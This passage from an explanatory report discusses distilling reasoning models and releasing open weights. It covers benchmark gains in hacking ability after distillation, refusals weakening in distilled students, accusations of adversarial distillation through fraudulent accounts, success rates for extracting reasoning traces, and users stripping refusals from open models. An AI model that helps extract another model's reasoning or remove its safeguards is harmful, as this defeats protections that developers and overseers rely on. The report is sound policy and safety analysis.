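| ExploitBench, after | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

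The student model trained on full traces showed more hacking ability than the one trained on summaries when it could reason at length, even though the training tasks were legitimate. With a small token limit, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other student models and training methods.

These scores measure ability, so they support only half of OpenAI's argument. The university studies provide better evidence on refusals. Refusals often weaken after distillation, though Yong and Bach largely prevented this with a few safety examples. A student model can therefore lack safeguards because of how its developers trained it, but distillation doesn't make this inevitable.

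OpenAI has a commercial reason to discourage copying, since a good model distilled from its models can compete with them. Its new usage policy, which took effect the day it published the post, forbids customers from using its models' outputs to train, grade or select data for a substitute. OpenAI also supports sanctions on foreign organizations that extract American models' abilities, and tighter controls on chip exports. It would benefit from these restrictions even if distilled models were safe, though that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

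The leading companies don't object to distillation itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method", but accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that OpenAI offers distillation tools to its business customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) separates authorized from adversarial distillation, a distinction that depends largely on permission.

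By that standard, much university distillation is authorized. OpenThinker3 learned from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek publishes its models under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them freely. But universities have also distilled closed models, as Stanford did for Alpaca. In February 2026, OpenAI told American lawmakers that Chinese AI providers and university research labs were using its models in ways that could help them build competitors, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

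Researchers have good reasons to want full traces. Distilling from them gives a small group a capable reasoning model without the cost of developing one from scratch, and the group can publish the examples so that others can check its results. Safety researchers also study traces. Yong and Bach had the full text, so they could find the sentences in which models reasoned their way into complying, which a summary might have left out. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that hiding traces makes agents harder to supervise, because a trace often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

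Technical defences may settle part of the dispute. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president also sees a technical solution. If these defences work as well outside the company, legal limits that could also affect researchers are less necessary. But the defences don't affect models that people can already download. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code.

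### Benefits to research and wider control

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps aren't enough to determine whether a group should release a model, because the steps don't include weighing the risk against the benefits or the downsides of withholding it. The steps also cover only the risks that someone has thought of.

The benefits to research depend on what a group publishes. With weights alone, researchers can study a model's activations, change them and repeat an experiment years later. They can't rely on being able to repeat an experiment with a closed model, because companies regularly retire old versions. A company's safety filters can also block legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people abuse each other online. To find out whether a model learned a bias from its training examples, researchers need those examples as well as the weights.

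A release's benefits, like its risks, depend on what is already available. K2 Think V2 adds little for an attacker or for someone who just wants a capable assistant, since Qwen 3.8 is better and smaller. It adds much more for someone who studies how models develop, because MBZUAI published the training data, the code and checkpoints from midway through the base model's training. Few models of that size come with all of these.

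A small Qwen model trained on a thousand extra examples offers less, because Alibaba's original training data remains private. The extra examples can still be valuable. Stanford published the ones used to train s1.1, so Yong and Bach could rule out the simplest explanation for its models' excuses, which was that the models had copied the excuses from the training data.

The other main benefit is wider control of the technology. Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, lists concern about concentrated power among the reasons people want open models. When a company keeps its model closed, it alone decides what the model may output. With open weights, a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to a company, and speakers of a neglected language can improve how well the model works in their language. Thinking Machines, which also has an interest in open models,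 argues that without strong open models, the skill to train and deploy AI could be concentrated in a few laboratories.

University releases provide only partial independence. A group that fine-tunes Qwen still depends on Alibaba's choices, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the chip market. Ai2, MBZUAI and the Swiss Apertus consortium offer more independence because they pre-train their own models. Users who are free to change a model are also free to remove its refusals, so a developer can't both offer full control and guarantee that the safeguards will stay.

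A group releasing a small model built on public weights can keep these benefits and still attend to safety. It can publish everything, include safety examples in the training data and report how often the model refuses. Other researchers still get the full release, and a school choosing a homework assistant can check the refusal rate. A large model trained to act as an agent needs more caution, because it is harder to predict what it could do without refusals. Its developers could publish the data and smaller models first, and withhold the largest model's weights until they have tested a copy without safeguards.
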